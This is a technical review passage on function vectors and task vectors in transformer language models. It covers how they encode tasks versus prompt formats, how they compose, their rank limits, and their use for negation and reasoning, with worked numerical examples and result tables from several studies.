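4. The weights match the Bayesian posterior, βₖ(t) ≈ P(task k | s₁, …, sₜ), which is the probability of each task given the tokens so far.

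If the fourth property holds, the best prediction is the same mix of the individual tasks' predictions:

P(next token = a) = Σₖ βₖ(t) P(a | task k, sₜ)

Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer layers can approximate this prediction from such hidden states, but they do not show that training will find the solution.

### Two tasks with numbers

Suppose there are two tasks, each a coin, and they are equally common. Coin A lands heads (H) with probability 0.8, and coin B with probability 0.4. Let the hidden state have two entries, with μ = (0.5, 2), θ(A) = (1, 0) and θ(B) = (−1, 0). The token term is (0, 0.3) after heads and (0, −0.3) after tails (T).

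After two heads, the likelihoods are 0.8² = 0.64 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B. The posterior for A is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. The mix of task vectors is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) = (0.6, 0). The hidden state is (0.5, 2) + (0.6, 0) + (0, 0.3) = (1.1, 2.3). The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

| Sequence | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Weight on A | Hidden state | Probability of heads next |
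|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.667 | (0.833, 2.3) | 0.667 |
| HH | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.800 | (1.1, 2.3) | 0.720 |
| HHT | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.571 | (0.643, 1.7) | 0.629 |

The tail lowers the first entry because a tail is evidence for coin B, and it lowers the second because the current token has changed.

Each flip that lands heads multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and each flip that lands tails multiplies them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Taking logarithms turns these factors into terms that add, so an attention head that sums or averages information from earlier tokens is well suited to collecting such evidence. Wang and colleagues found additive function vectors, which are compatible with this, but did not test whether the weights follow a posterior.

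### Tests of the account

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains, with three tasks for each. At the end of the context, the task and the current token explained more than 90% of the variation in hidden states in every reported layer. In most layers and positions, a weighted mix of task vectors fitted the hidden states closely, and the fitted weights tracked the true posterior probabilities of the tasks.

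The fit was worse in the last two layers of the Markov model, where the mix explained only 60% and 52% of the variation. In these layers, the effect of the current token depended on the task. Some change of this kind is expected, since the model must eventually combine the task with the current state to predict the next state.

The weights also affect the output. The researchers replaced them with random ones and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from the mix that the new weights implied. The average divergence was 0.03 for dice and 0.06 for Markov chains, compared with 0.11 and 0.23 when they left the hidden states alone. Assigning the vectors to the wrong tasks did not steer the model properly, so the individual vectors matter, not just the space they span.

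The evidence is weaker for large language models. Yan and colleagues built vectors for three personas in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then gave the model up to 128 statements by one of them. The weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95. It should rise, but nobody can calculate the exact posterior for such prompts, and the researchers did not intervene on the vectors.

### Tasks the model has not seen

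A mix of known tasks cannot represent every new one. Three task vectors that sum to zero span at most two dimensions, whereas the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five. A second theorem gives a lower bound on how far the hidden states must move from the space of task vectors:

distance ≥ (c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

The correct predictions vary in d dimensions, and the task vectors span k dimensions. The prediction error is δ, L limits how quickly predictions can change with the hidden state, and c and C are positive constants. The last term shrinks quickly as d/k grows, so a model that predicts new tasks accurately must use directions outside the span of the task vectors.

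In one set of experiments, three common tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a growing number of rare tasks made up the rest. The models treated new tasks as mixes of known ones when there were few rare tasks, but with many, they used statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face of a die had come up. The hidden states for new tasks then became nearly perpendicular to the space of the common tasks' vectors.

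Random directions in 128 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular too, so removing parts of the hidden state is a better test. In the dice model, removing the task-vector part eliminated all the benefit of context on the common tasks but only 12% of it on new tasks. Removing a separate set of directions, chosen for its effect on rare tasks, eliminated 96% of the benefit on new tasks and 4% on the common ones. The same model can therefore use largely separate directions to recognise familiar tasks and to learn new ones.

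When 12 pre-trained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights were given word tasks with an unnatural change to the input or answer, their hidden states mostly stayed nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the ordinary tasks. Gemma 3 4B was an exception.

### Brackets and long-range dependence

The theory works when a compact summary of the context is enough to predict what comes next. In the dice, regression and Markov experiments, the task and the current token provide that summary. Markov chains that depend on up to ten previous tokens also fit the theory if the summary uses a window of that length instead of the current token.

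Yan and colleagues built a case without such a summary. They took balanced strings of 20 brackets and placed the brackets, in order, at random positions among random digits. Each string counted as one task. To predict the next bracket, the model may need to know about an opening bracket any distance back.

The trained model predicted almost as well as possible, but its hidden states lacked even the first of the four properties. At positions where distant brackets had to match, the last three planted brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden states. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of it unexplained, while the complete sequence of brackets so far left about 3% unexplained. The model had memorised that sequence, and its hidden state did not settle into a task part plus a token part. Averaging such states would still produce a vector, but it would not have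 the meaning that the theory gives it. It remains open which kinds of natural text are more like the dice than the brackets.

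## Does a vector encode the task or the way the task was asked?

A function vector partly encodes the task and partly the way the task was asked. It can make a model perform the task in prompts very different from the ones it came from. But two vectors for the same task can be almost perpendicular if one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

### New templates and ordinary sentences

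Todd and colleagues extracted GPT-J's function vectors from prompts in one template and tested them on 20 others, which had different introductory text and separators between inputs and outputs. The vectors raised average accuracy on the six main tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts without examples, and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled examples. Accuracy with the vectors was lower than in the original template and varied more.

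The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues put a word into one of five sentence openings and counted a success if the right antonym appeared within the next five tokens. GPT-J succeeded 0% to 3% of the time without the vector and 46% to 68% of the time with it. One opening was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where an antonym is the wrong continuation. With the vector, the model still produced the antonym 52.7% of the time, so the vector can override the meaning of the sentence.

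The vector for translating English words into French sometimes affected more than the translated word. After a similar opening about the word "link", GPT-J gave "lien" and then wrote the rest of the sentence in French. The examples had shown only single words, so the vector seems to promote French in general as well as word-by-word translation.

In all these prompts, though, the answer is the next word in the text, as it was in the original template. These tests therefore do not show whether the vectors would work in a format that needs a different kind of answer.

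### Decoding a vector into words

Todd and colleagues checked whether a function vector only makes certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. They took the calculation that turns GPT-J's final hidden state into probabilities for about 50,000 tokens and applied it directly to the function vectors. For most tasks, the most probable tokens were possible answers.

They then searched for a new vector that gave the original's top 100 tokens the same probabilities. If the original's effect came from those tokens, the new vector should work just as well. They also built another that matched the probabilities of all tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy on prompts without examples.

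| Task | Some of the most probable tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, negate | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tenses | received, changed, killed | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
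| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

On four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens was almost useless, even though it matched the chosen probabilities very closely. The original vector must therefore contain something besides its most probable words.

The capitals task is a partial exception. A vector that promotes the names of capitals may be nearly enough, because the country in the prompt already makes the right one more likely. But accuracy on this task varied widely, and, oddly, matching more tokens made the result worse.

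The last column is harder to interpret. A vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 entries, so matching all 50,000 probabilities nearly recovers the original vector. The better results for antonyms and French therefore do not show that those vectors consist of words.

### One concept in two formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran a harder test of format in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They used seven relations between words, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts, where the model had to give the letter of one of four options. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

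They selected heads by average indirect effect over all the formats, then summed those heads' outputs for each prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they were for different concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt.

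The answer letters could have caused this grouping, since a vector that leads the model to answer "(b)" might well differ from one that leads it to answer with a word. Opiełka and colleagues therefore also had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word itself, and the vectors still grouped by format.

The low similarity between formats doesn't seem to come only from heads specific to one format, because heads shared by every format show it too. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads were among the top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, their outputs grouped by concept, so they carried information about the task. But across the two types of question, their outputs for the same concept were again nearly perpendicular.

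### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of similarity. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of their 1,050 prompts. They compared the resulting table S with a table D, which has a 1 where two prompts share a concept and a 0 elsewhere:

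score(head) = ρ(S, D)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the similarities and not their size.

Suppose there are just four prompts, for antonyms and plurals in two formats, and two heads with these similarities:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plural open, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
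| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Head 1's two highest similarities are for the pairs that share a concept, and it scores 0.83, the highest possible here. Head 2 groups the prompts by format and scores 0.

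A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the best-scoring heads. In all four models, these vectors grouped mainly by concept, though some trace of the format remained. The grouping is partly by construction, because the researchers chose the heads for this property.

More surprisingly, the two sets of heads overlap very little. The top 20 heads on each ranking had between zero and four in common, depending on the model. The rankings are still somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 heads on each ranking had 28 in common, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

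### Injecting the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors' effects on ambiguous English prompts, each with three examples of one concept and two of translation into French. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the query. The researchers added a vector for the non-translation concept, extracted from one of the three formats, and measured how the probabilities changed. With the query "salty" and no added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest increases, in percentage points, when they added each antonym vector.

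| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | beginnings of two French antonyms, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

This is one query, but the pattern was common. Function vectors usually had a stronger effect than concept vectors when they came from open-ended English prompts, but often lost it when they came from another format. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also made the French translation more likely. Those from Spanish prompts did so almost as much, so function vectors seem to carry a general signal to use a foreign language.

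With concept vectors, the prompt determined the output language. In a repeat of the experiment with ambiguous Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts led the model towards the Spanish antonym.

But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a task already present in the prompt, but that starting a task requires a function vector. They offer two explanations, and their experiments don't show which is right. The concept heads may detect a task that the function-vector heads then carry out, or they may be a backup that the model does not normally need.

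The comparison somewhat favours concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the injection strength based on the average effect across all formats of antonym prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, this meant multiplying the vectors by 10, which also amplifies any format information in them. A weaker injection might have produced fewer opening brackets.

### Examples and instructions

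Instructions differ from examples more than one template differs from another. Davidson and colleagues extended the function vector method to instructions on 50 tasks. They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they corrupted prompts by replacing the instruction with meaningless tokens, a piece of Wikipedia text or the instruction for another task, each of similar length and probability.

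In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither examples nor instructions. They were much less effective on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors derived from examples are usually tested.

Seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B were in the top 20 for both examples and instructions. This overlap is small for two descriptions of the same task, but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads in the 8B model would share fewer than one on average. The shared heads' outputs for examples and instructions were more alike in later layers. The heads chosen for instructions had smaller causal effects, which suggests that the models spread information about the task more widely when it is given as instructions.

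Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two contain different information, but they also found that, for some models and prompts, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger injection, and nobody has yet measured how much.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from the heads chosen for instructions, using those heads' outputs on examples, and from the heads chosen for examples, using their outputs on instructions. Both mixtures worked less well than ordinary vectors, but the loss was mostly smaller with the instruction heads. These heads seem to play a minor part in learning from examples too, while the heads chosen for examples seem less useful for following instructions.

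Vectors from examples worked well at every stage of OLMo 2 7B's training. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the pre-trained version, but improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on human-style preferences. In three of the pre-trained models tested, an instruction vector from the model's later, instruction-following version raised accuracy nearly to that version's level. These pre-trained models could already use the information in these vectors, even if they did not produce it well themselves.

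### Heads that name the task

The outputs of some attention heads are another candidate for a common representation, alongside function vectors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded the outputs of individual heads and found some that produce words for the task itself. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of Japan, the output of one such head decoded to "cities" and "towns". For antonyms, the output of another decoded to "opposite" and "reverse". The function vector for capitals instead decodes to possible answers such as Moscow.

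Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style, its top ten decoded tokens include at least one from a list of words that describe the task. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. They were largely distinct from the top 20 function-vector heads.

The threshold is low, since a head can qualify even if its output fails to name the task in nine prompts out of ten. Two prompts can also share a head without sharing a task. The head that produced "cities" for capitals produced "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker. A better test is whether the heads' outputs have the same effect.

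Yang and colleagues averaged these outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the query. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. Depending on the task, the intervention recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, so for some tasks the lexical heads account for only a small part of the mechanism.

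The heads also help explain why accuracy can depend on how a task is asked. They were more active on prompts the model answered correctly, and on 14 of the 17 tasks their activity rose with accuracy as the number of examples grew. Strengthening them corrected some of the wrong answers. Ambiguous examples weakened them. For example, after the pair Hwasong-6 and North Korea, which could illustrate either a product's maker or its country, heads for the maker became less active and heads for the country became more active.

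### Moving an operation between symbols

If a model represents an operation independently of its material, the difference between two operations on numbers should also work on letters. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and four-digit binary strings. The operations were taking the next item, taking the previous item and reflecting the sequence. For an item x, the difference between operations A and B at a given layer is

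Δ(x) = h(B, x) − h(A, x)

For example, prompt A might ask for the number after 3 and prompt B for the number before it. Shan adds the difference between their hidden states (B minus A) while the model finds the letter after i, which should move the answer from j towards h. The difference is computed separately for each item, so this tests something less general than a function vector.

Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations in advance, and required each to pass on two separate sets of prompts. Only one passed both, changing "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters with one wording. The model often performed the operations too unreliably to be tested, so the other 35 do not all count as failed transfers. In the second set, only six combinations qualified for measurement, and three of them passed.

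In the successful case, the intervention produced 55% of the full change from one operation's answer to the other's. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3%, but differences between the wrong operations produced about 29%, so much of the effect was not specific to the operation. The study is modest evidence that one operation has a partly shared direction across two kinds of symbols, because it has one author, tested one model, and its plan was not publicly registered.

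### Different directions, similar effects

A vector's effect depends on how the later layers respond to it, while cosine similarity depends on all its entries. Suppose the first entry of a vector carries the task, and the other two carry the format:

antonym, open = (1, 4, 0)

antonym, multiple-choice = (1, 0, 4)

plural, open = (−1, 4, 0)

plural, multiple-choice = (−1, 0, 4)

The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/17, or about 0.06. The antonym and plural vectors from open-ended prompts have a similarity of 15/17, or about 0.88, although their task entries are opposite. If a later layer responds only to the task entry, both antonym vectors will have the same effect. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore share a small component that matters, which resembles the pattern Opiełka and colleagues found. Opiełka and colleagues argue that an abstract concept should show up as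 cosine similarity, but a large format component can hide it.

Alternatively, the vectors may share no component. The later layers are nonlinear and can respond in the same way to separate directions, for example if the model has learned a different way of getting the answer for each format.

Opiełka and colleagues found direct evidence that a head's output on prompts in one format can help the model answer prompts in another. They recorded heads' outputs on multiple-choice prompts and inserted them, one head at a time, into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. In the other direction, the most effective head raised it by only 2 points. The most effective heads for these transfers included function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads.

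Prompt format is a serious confound when task similarity is measured by cosine. If some tasks use open-ended prompts and others use multiple-choice prompts, their vectors may group by format even when the tasks are unrelated. This also matters for comparisons with benchmark scores, because many benchmarks are multiple-choice. Using one format throughout avoids these false groups, but a large shared component can then make every pair of tasks look alike. Hendel and colleagues' clusters show that a task's vectors are stable across different sets of examples, but not that they are stable across formats.

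One remedy is to extract a vector for every task in several formats, then subtract each format's average vector. In the example above, this leaves (1, 0, 0) for antonyms and (−1, 0, 0) for plurals in both formats. If real vectors for the same task line up across formats after the subtraction, they share a task component, but if they remain perpendicular, the method has not revealed one. Subtracting the average also lowers the baseline for similarity between tasks. For n tasks whose centred vectors have equal length, the average cosine between different tasks is −1/(n − 1). With only two tasks, the cosine is always −1, even if the original vectors were very similar.

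## Which tasks can one vector hold, and can vectors be combined?

If related tasks share components, it should be possible to build a vector for a new task from the vectors of known ones. Todd and colleagues tested this in GPT-J with tasks on lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy asks for Italy, First-Capital asks for Rome, and Last-Copy asks for France. They extracted a function vector for each and used the three to compute a vector for Last-Capital, whose answer is Paris:

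v(Last-Capital) = v(Last-Copy) + v(First-Capital) − v(First-Copy)

This makes the four vectors the corners of a parallelogram, so the difference between the vectors for copying and naming capitals is the same whether the model must use the first word or the last.

### Building a vector from three others

Suppose the first entry of each vector says which word to select (−1 for the first, 1 for the last), the second says what to do with it (−1 for copy, 1 for name the capital), and the third represents the list format and is always 3. The calculation is then

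(1, −1, 3) + (−1, 1, 3) − (−1, −1, 3) = (1, 1, 3)

The result is the vector for selecting the last word and naming its capital. Without the subtraction, the instructions would cancel out and the format would count twice, giving (0, 0, 6).

Todd and colleagues combined each of eight word operations with selecting the last word. The table gives GPT-J's percentage accuracy on all queries, including those it gets wrong when given examples. They gave the model no examples when they injected a vector.

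| Task | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Country-Capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Last-Product-Company | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Last-Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Last-Present-Past | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Last-Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Last-English-French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven tasks, though the difference for plurals is within the margin of error. On three tasks it also beat prompting with ten examples, and for capitals its accuracy was nearly twice as high. It almost always failed at translation into French.

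Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because selecting a word and transforming it are separate parts of a task, with separate mechanisms in the model. But all eight tasks have this form, so the suggestion does not explain why composition works for capitals and fails for French. The past-tense result shows that extraction can be a problem too. GPT-J does this task well with examples, but even the vector extracted directly from the task gives only 18%. The successes would be easier to interpret if the table included results for the First-Capital vector alone, because that vector may sometimes produce the capital of the last country.

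Addition has a more basic limit, because vectors have the same sum in any order, while the result of two operations often depends on which comes first. Doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, but adding one and then doubling gives 8. The sum of a doubling vector and an add-one vector cannot specify which order the model should use. The list tasks avoid this problem, because the model has to select a country before it can name the capital.

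The model itself may also be unable to combine operations it can do separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often models fail a two-step task in cases where they can do each step. This share fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model tested, with 1 billion weights, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. A composed vector can therefore fail because the model cannot do the combined task. This may be part of the problem with Last-Antonym, but it cannot be the main problem with past tenses or plurals, where GPT-J reached about 90% when given examples.

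Ilharco and colleagues found analogies of the same form for weights, as did *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026), where recombined parameter vectors performed new functions. Whether weight vectors combine additively can depend on the prompt. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) measured a 6.9-point departure from additivity on code prompts, which shrank to 0.3 points when the same prompts were in the template used for fine-tuning.

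### A vector as a single example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose that a task vector injected into a model's activations acts like one example in the prompt, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples (a later version of the paper calls it a "representative" demonstration). If this is right, one vector cannot hold some tasks that a model can learn from many examples.

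They derive the limit for a simplified transformer with linear attention. Each task is a matrix W, and the model must infer it from pairs of vectors with y = Wx. A single attention layer can do this by estimating

W′ ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and predicting W′x for a new input x. Each term is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single direction. Adding terms from different examples can raise the rank, so several examples can describe a richer mapping.

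Dong and colleagues then add arrow tokens between inputs and outputs, as in real prompts. They prove that training has solutions in which an arrow's hidden state contains weighted sums of the inputs and of the outputs:

x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

If this state is the only example in a new prompt, the estimate becomes W′ ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one no matter how many examples went into the sums.

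A rank-one matrix cannot swap two vectors x and y unless y = x or y = −x. If W = abᵀ, then Wx = a(b · x), so every output is a multiple of a. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice must return x, so c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1.

For example, let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). Two separate examples, x → y and y → x, give

yxᵀ + xyᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

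where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps the two vectors correctly. Summing the examples first gives x̄ = ȳ = (1, 1), and the matrix becomes [1 1; 1 1]. It turns both x and y into (1, 1), which does not distinguish between the two answers.

### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested this in LLaMA 7B by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. A prompt could contain a → A, B → b and c → C, so the model had to change small letters to capitals and vice versa. The table gives percentage accuracy. Each prompt used for extraction contained ten examples.

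| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter ↔ capital | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Verb ↔ gerund | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Present ↔ past tense | 91 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| English ↔ French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |

The vectors worked well in each direction separately but poorly when the task combined both. On the letter task, the model usually gave the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The results for French and past tenses are weaker evidence, because the model also did poorly on those when it had examples.

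The theory allows two exceptions, copying (y = x) and antonyms (roughly y = −x). With the vector, the model scored 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% with examples.

The rank limit can't apply literally to whole words or letters in LLaMA. A rank-one map sends every input to the same line, so it could not turn each lowercase letter into its capital, yet the vector does this in 91% of cases. The model presumably gets the letter from the query and uses the vector only to change its case. The limit may then be a better description of a few relevant features than of the complete mapping, but the derivation does not establish this.

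Another possible explanation is that the saved state contains only the operation needed for the dummy query. For example, if a prompt that mixes both directions ends with the dummy query D, the model only needs to convert a capital to lowercase at that arrow. The saved state would then work for about half of the new queries. This would also explain the exceptions, since copying and antonyms use the same operation in both directions. Sorting the errors by the direction of the dummy query would help decide between the explanations.

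### How good an example is it?

Dong and colleagues also compared task vectors with examples in the prompt, using LLaMA 13B. On factual tasks, a vector with no examples scored 68.8%, nearly the same as the 69.5% from one example. On grammatical tasks, the vector scored 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one example. The vector also did better on translation, letter and list tasks, and tasks in both directions.

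This fits the idea that the vector condenses several examples into one unusually good example. But accuracy alone is weak evidence for this idea if a "representative" example can be much better than any real one. Wang and colleagues found that function vectors are approximately sums of contributions from each example, which supports the part of the conjecture about how the vector forms. Their finding does not show that later layers use the vector as they would use an example.

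If one vector contains too little information, several should help. Dong and colleagues replaced the hidden state at every arrow in a prompt, including the arrows in the examples, with vectors from different sets of examples. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on tasks in both directions was 67.2% without injection, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. The average over all five kinds of task rose from 81.5% without injection to 84.7% with one vector and 85.6% with a vector at every arrow.

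The additional vectors helped only a little, and on translation they sometimes made accuracy slightly worse. These prompts also still contained the words of the original examples, so the experiment does not show whether several vectors alone can specify a task that one cannot.

### Negation

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested vectors on two tasks, using sentences from product and service reviews. One task was to find the negating word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that the negation affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not", and the last word in its scope is "often". The test sentences contained combinations of words that had not appeared in the examples.

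They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion weights, and tested vectors only on sentences that the model got right when given ten examples. At the best layers, vectors for finding the negating word worked on about 90% of these sentences in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Vectors for scope worked on only 0% to 50% of them, depending on the model, the type of vector and the format of the answer.

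The success with negating words is limited evidence about negation. The researchers included only "not", "no" and "n't", so the vector only had to promote whichever of these three words was already in the sentence. With ten examples, the models found the right word 62% and 64% of the time, no better than the study's simple baseline at 65%.

Scope requires the model to analyse the structure of the sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the results were poor because the answer often has several words and because the models may not learn the concept of scope from the examples. Answer length cannot be the whole problem, because vectors also did badly when the model had to give only the last word. Activation task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because replacing the hidden state also removes misleading information from earlier layers.

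### Two trained vectors

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train two vectors on correct answers instead of extracting them from examples. They leave the model's weights unchanged and add the vectors to the input embeddings, which represent the tokens before the first layer. They add the readout vector to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer, and the context vector to most of the remaining tokens, including the question and any image.

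They examined the two vectors separately in Idefics2, a model with 8 billion weights that answers questions about pictures. For each prompt, they checked whether the right answer was the most probable of the task's possible answers, and whether the model produced it. The context vector alone improved the first measure by 10 percentage points on VQAv2 and 14 on OK-VQA, two sets of questions about pictures. But the model produced the right answer on only 0.3% and 10.5% of the prompts, respectively, because the most probable next token was usually not an answer. The readout vector alone made the model answer, and both measures were highest with the two vectors together.

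The two vectors have separate roles because Ding and colleagues trained them together. When they trained a context vector alone, the model reached 72.8% on VQAv2, compared with 73.5% with both vectors. A single vector can therefore learn both to improve the model's choice of answer and to make the model give that answer, at least on this task.

The second vector mattered much more on Hendel and colleagues' 18 text tasks. Ding and colleagues compared the pair with a single vector shared by all the same tokens. The pair scored 27.5 points higher in the third of cases where the two groups of tokens needed the most similar changes, and 43.7 points higher in the third where they needed the least similar changes. Over five language models, the pair averaged 91.5%, fifteen examples averaged 90.8%, and extracted activation task vectors averaged 75.8%.

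So a small change to the activations may be able to make a model do things that extracted vectors cannot. The comparison does not show that the model forms two such vectors by itself, because they were trained on up to 256 labelled queries per task. The pair also acts on many token positions, starting at the first layer, while an activation task vector acts on one position in a middle layer.

### Reasoning and longer outputs

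Most of these tasks have answers of one or two words. Li and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 on tasks with longer outputs, such as giving antonyms for three words or reversing a list. One task vector could support a longer output, but not one with unrelated parts. Tasks that required tracking a changing state depended on information spread over more tokens.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) found a similar result with a much larger collection of tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They built 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, with 30 input–output pairs for each. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, task vectors worked considerably better for some types of task than for others. The paper reports that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask.

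For multi-step reasoning, researchers have extracted vectors from worked solutions. *CoT Vectors* (2025) describes one method, named after chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer. The model processes the same question and answer with and without the reasoning in between. The vector at a given layer is

v = average over answer tokens a of [h(a, with reasoning) − h(a, without reasoning)]

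Averaging v over many problems gives a general reasoning vector. It should represent the effect of having reasoned regardless of the subject, unlike a function vector for capitals, which is tied to one subject.

It is hard to tell whether such a vector improves reasoning or only makes the model start a proper answer. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K about the cost of six erasers and eight pencils. Without the vector, the model began with an unrelated question about chocolates and then repeated one token 502 times. With the vector, it calculated 6 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 36 and checked the result with a short program. The first output contained no attempt at the problem, so the model may already have been able to do this arithmetic without the vector.

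*Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses narrower vectors, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The paper reports some transfer to GSM8K but notes that this benchmark does not isolate any one type of reasoning. A gain there could come from something the three types share, such as working through a problem in order.

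Another obstacle to using one fixed vector is that the hidden state changes as a solution progresses. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), models solved GSM8K and MATH-500 problems in steps that each began with a marker. The hidden states just before these markers occupied different regions for different steps, which became more distinct in later layers. The evidence is correlational, and the fixed format may have contributed to the separation, but it suggests that a vector suited to the beginning of a solution could be wrong for the end. A fixed vector would also be unsuitable if the model had to remember an entire sequence, as in Yan and colleagues' bracket experiment.

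### How far these tasks are from benchmarks

The most common test tasks are far simpler than most benchmark questions. In Ding and colleagues' version of the 18 text tasks, four tasks use only single letters and have 25 or 26 possible inputs, which leaves 12 or 13 test queries each. Other tasks ask for one translated word or one fact. A GSM8K problem requires the model to understand a situation, choose several calculations and use the result of each in the next. No published test described here shows an extracted vector that carries such a procedure by itself.

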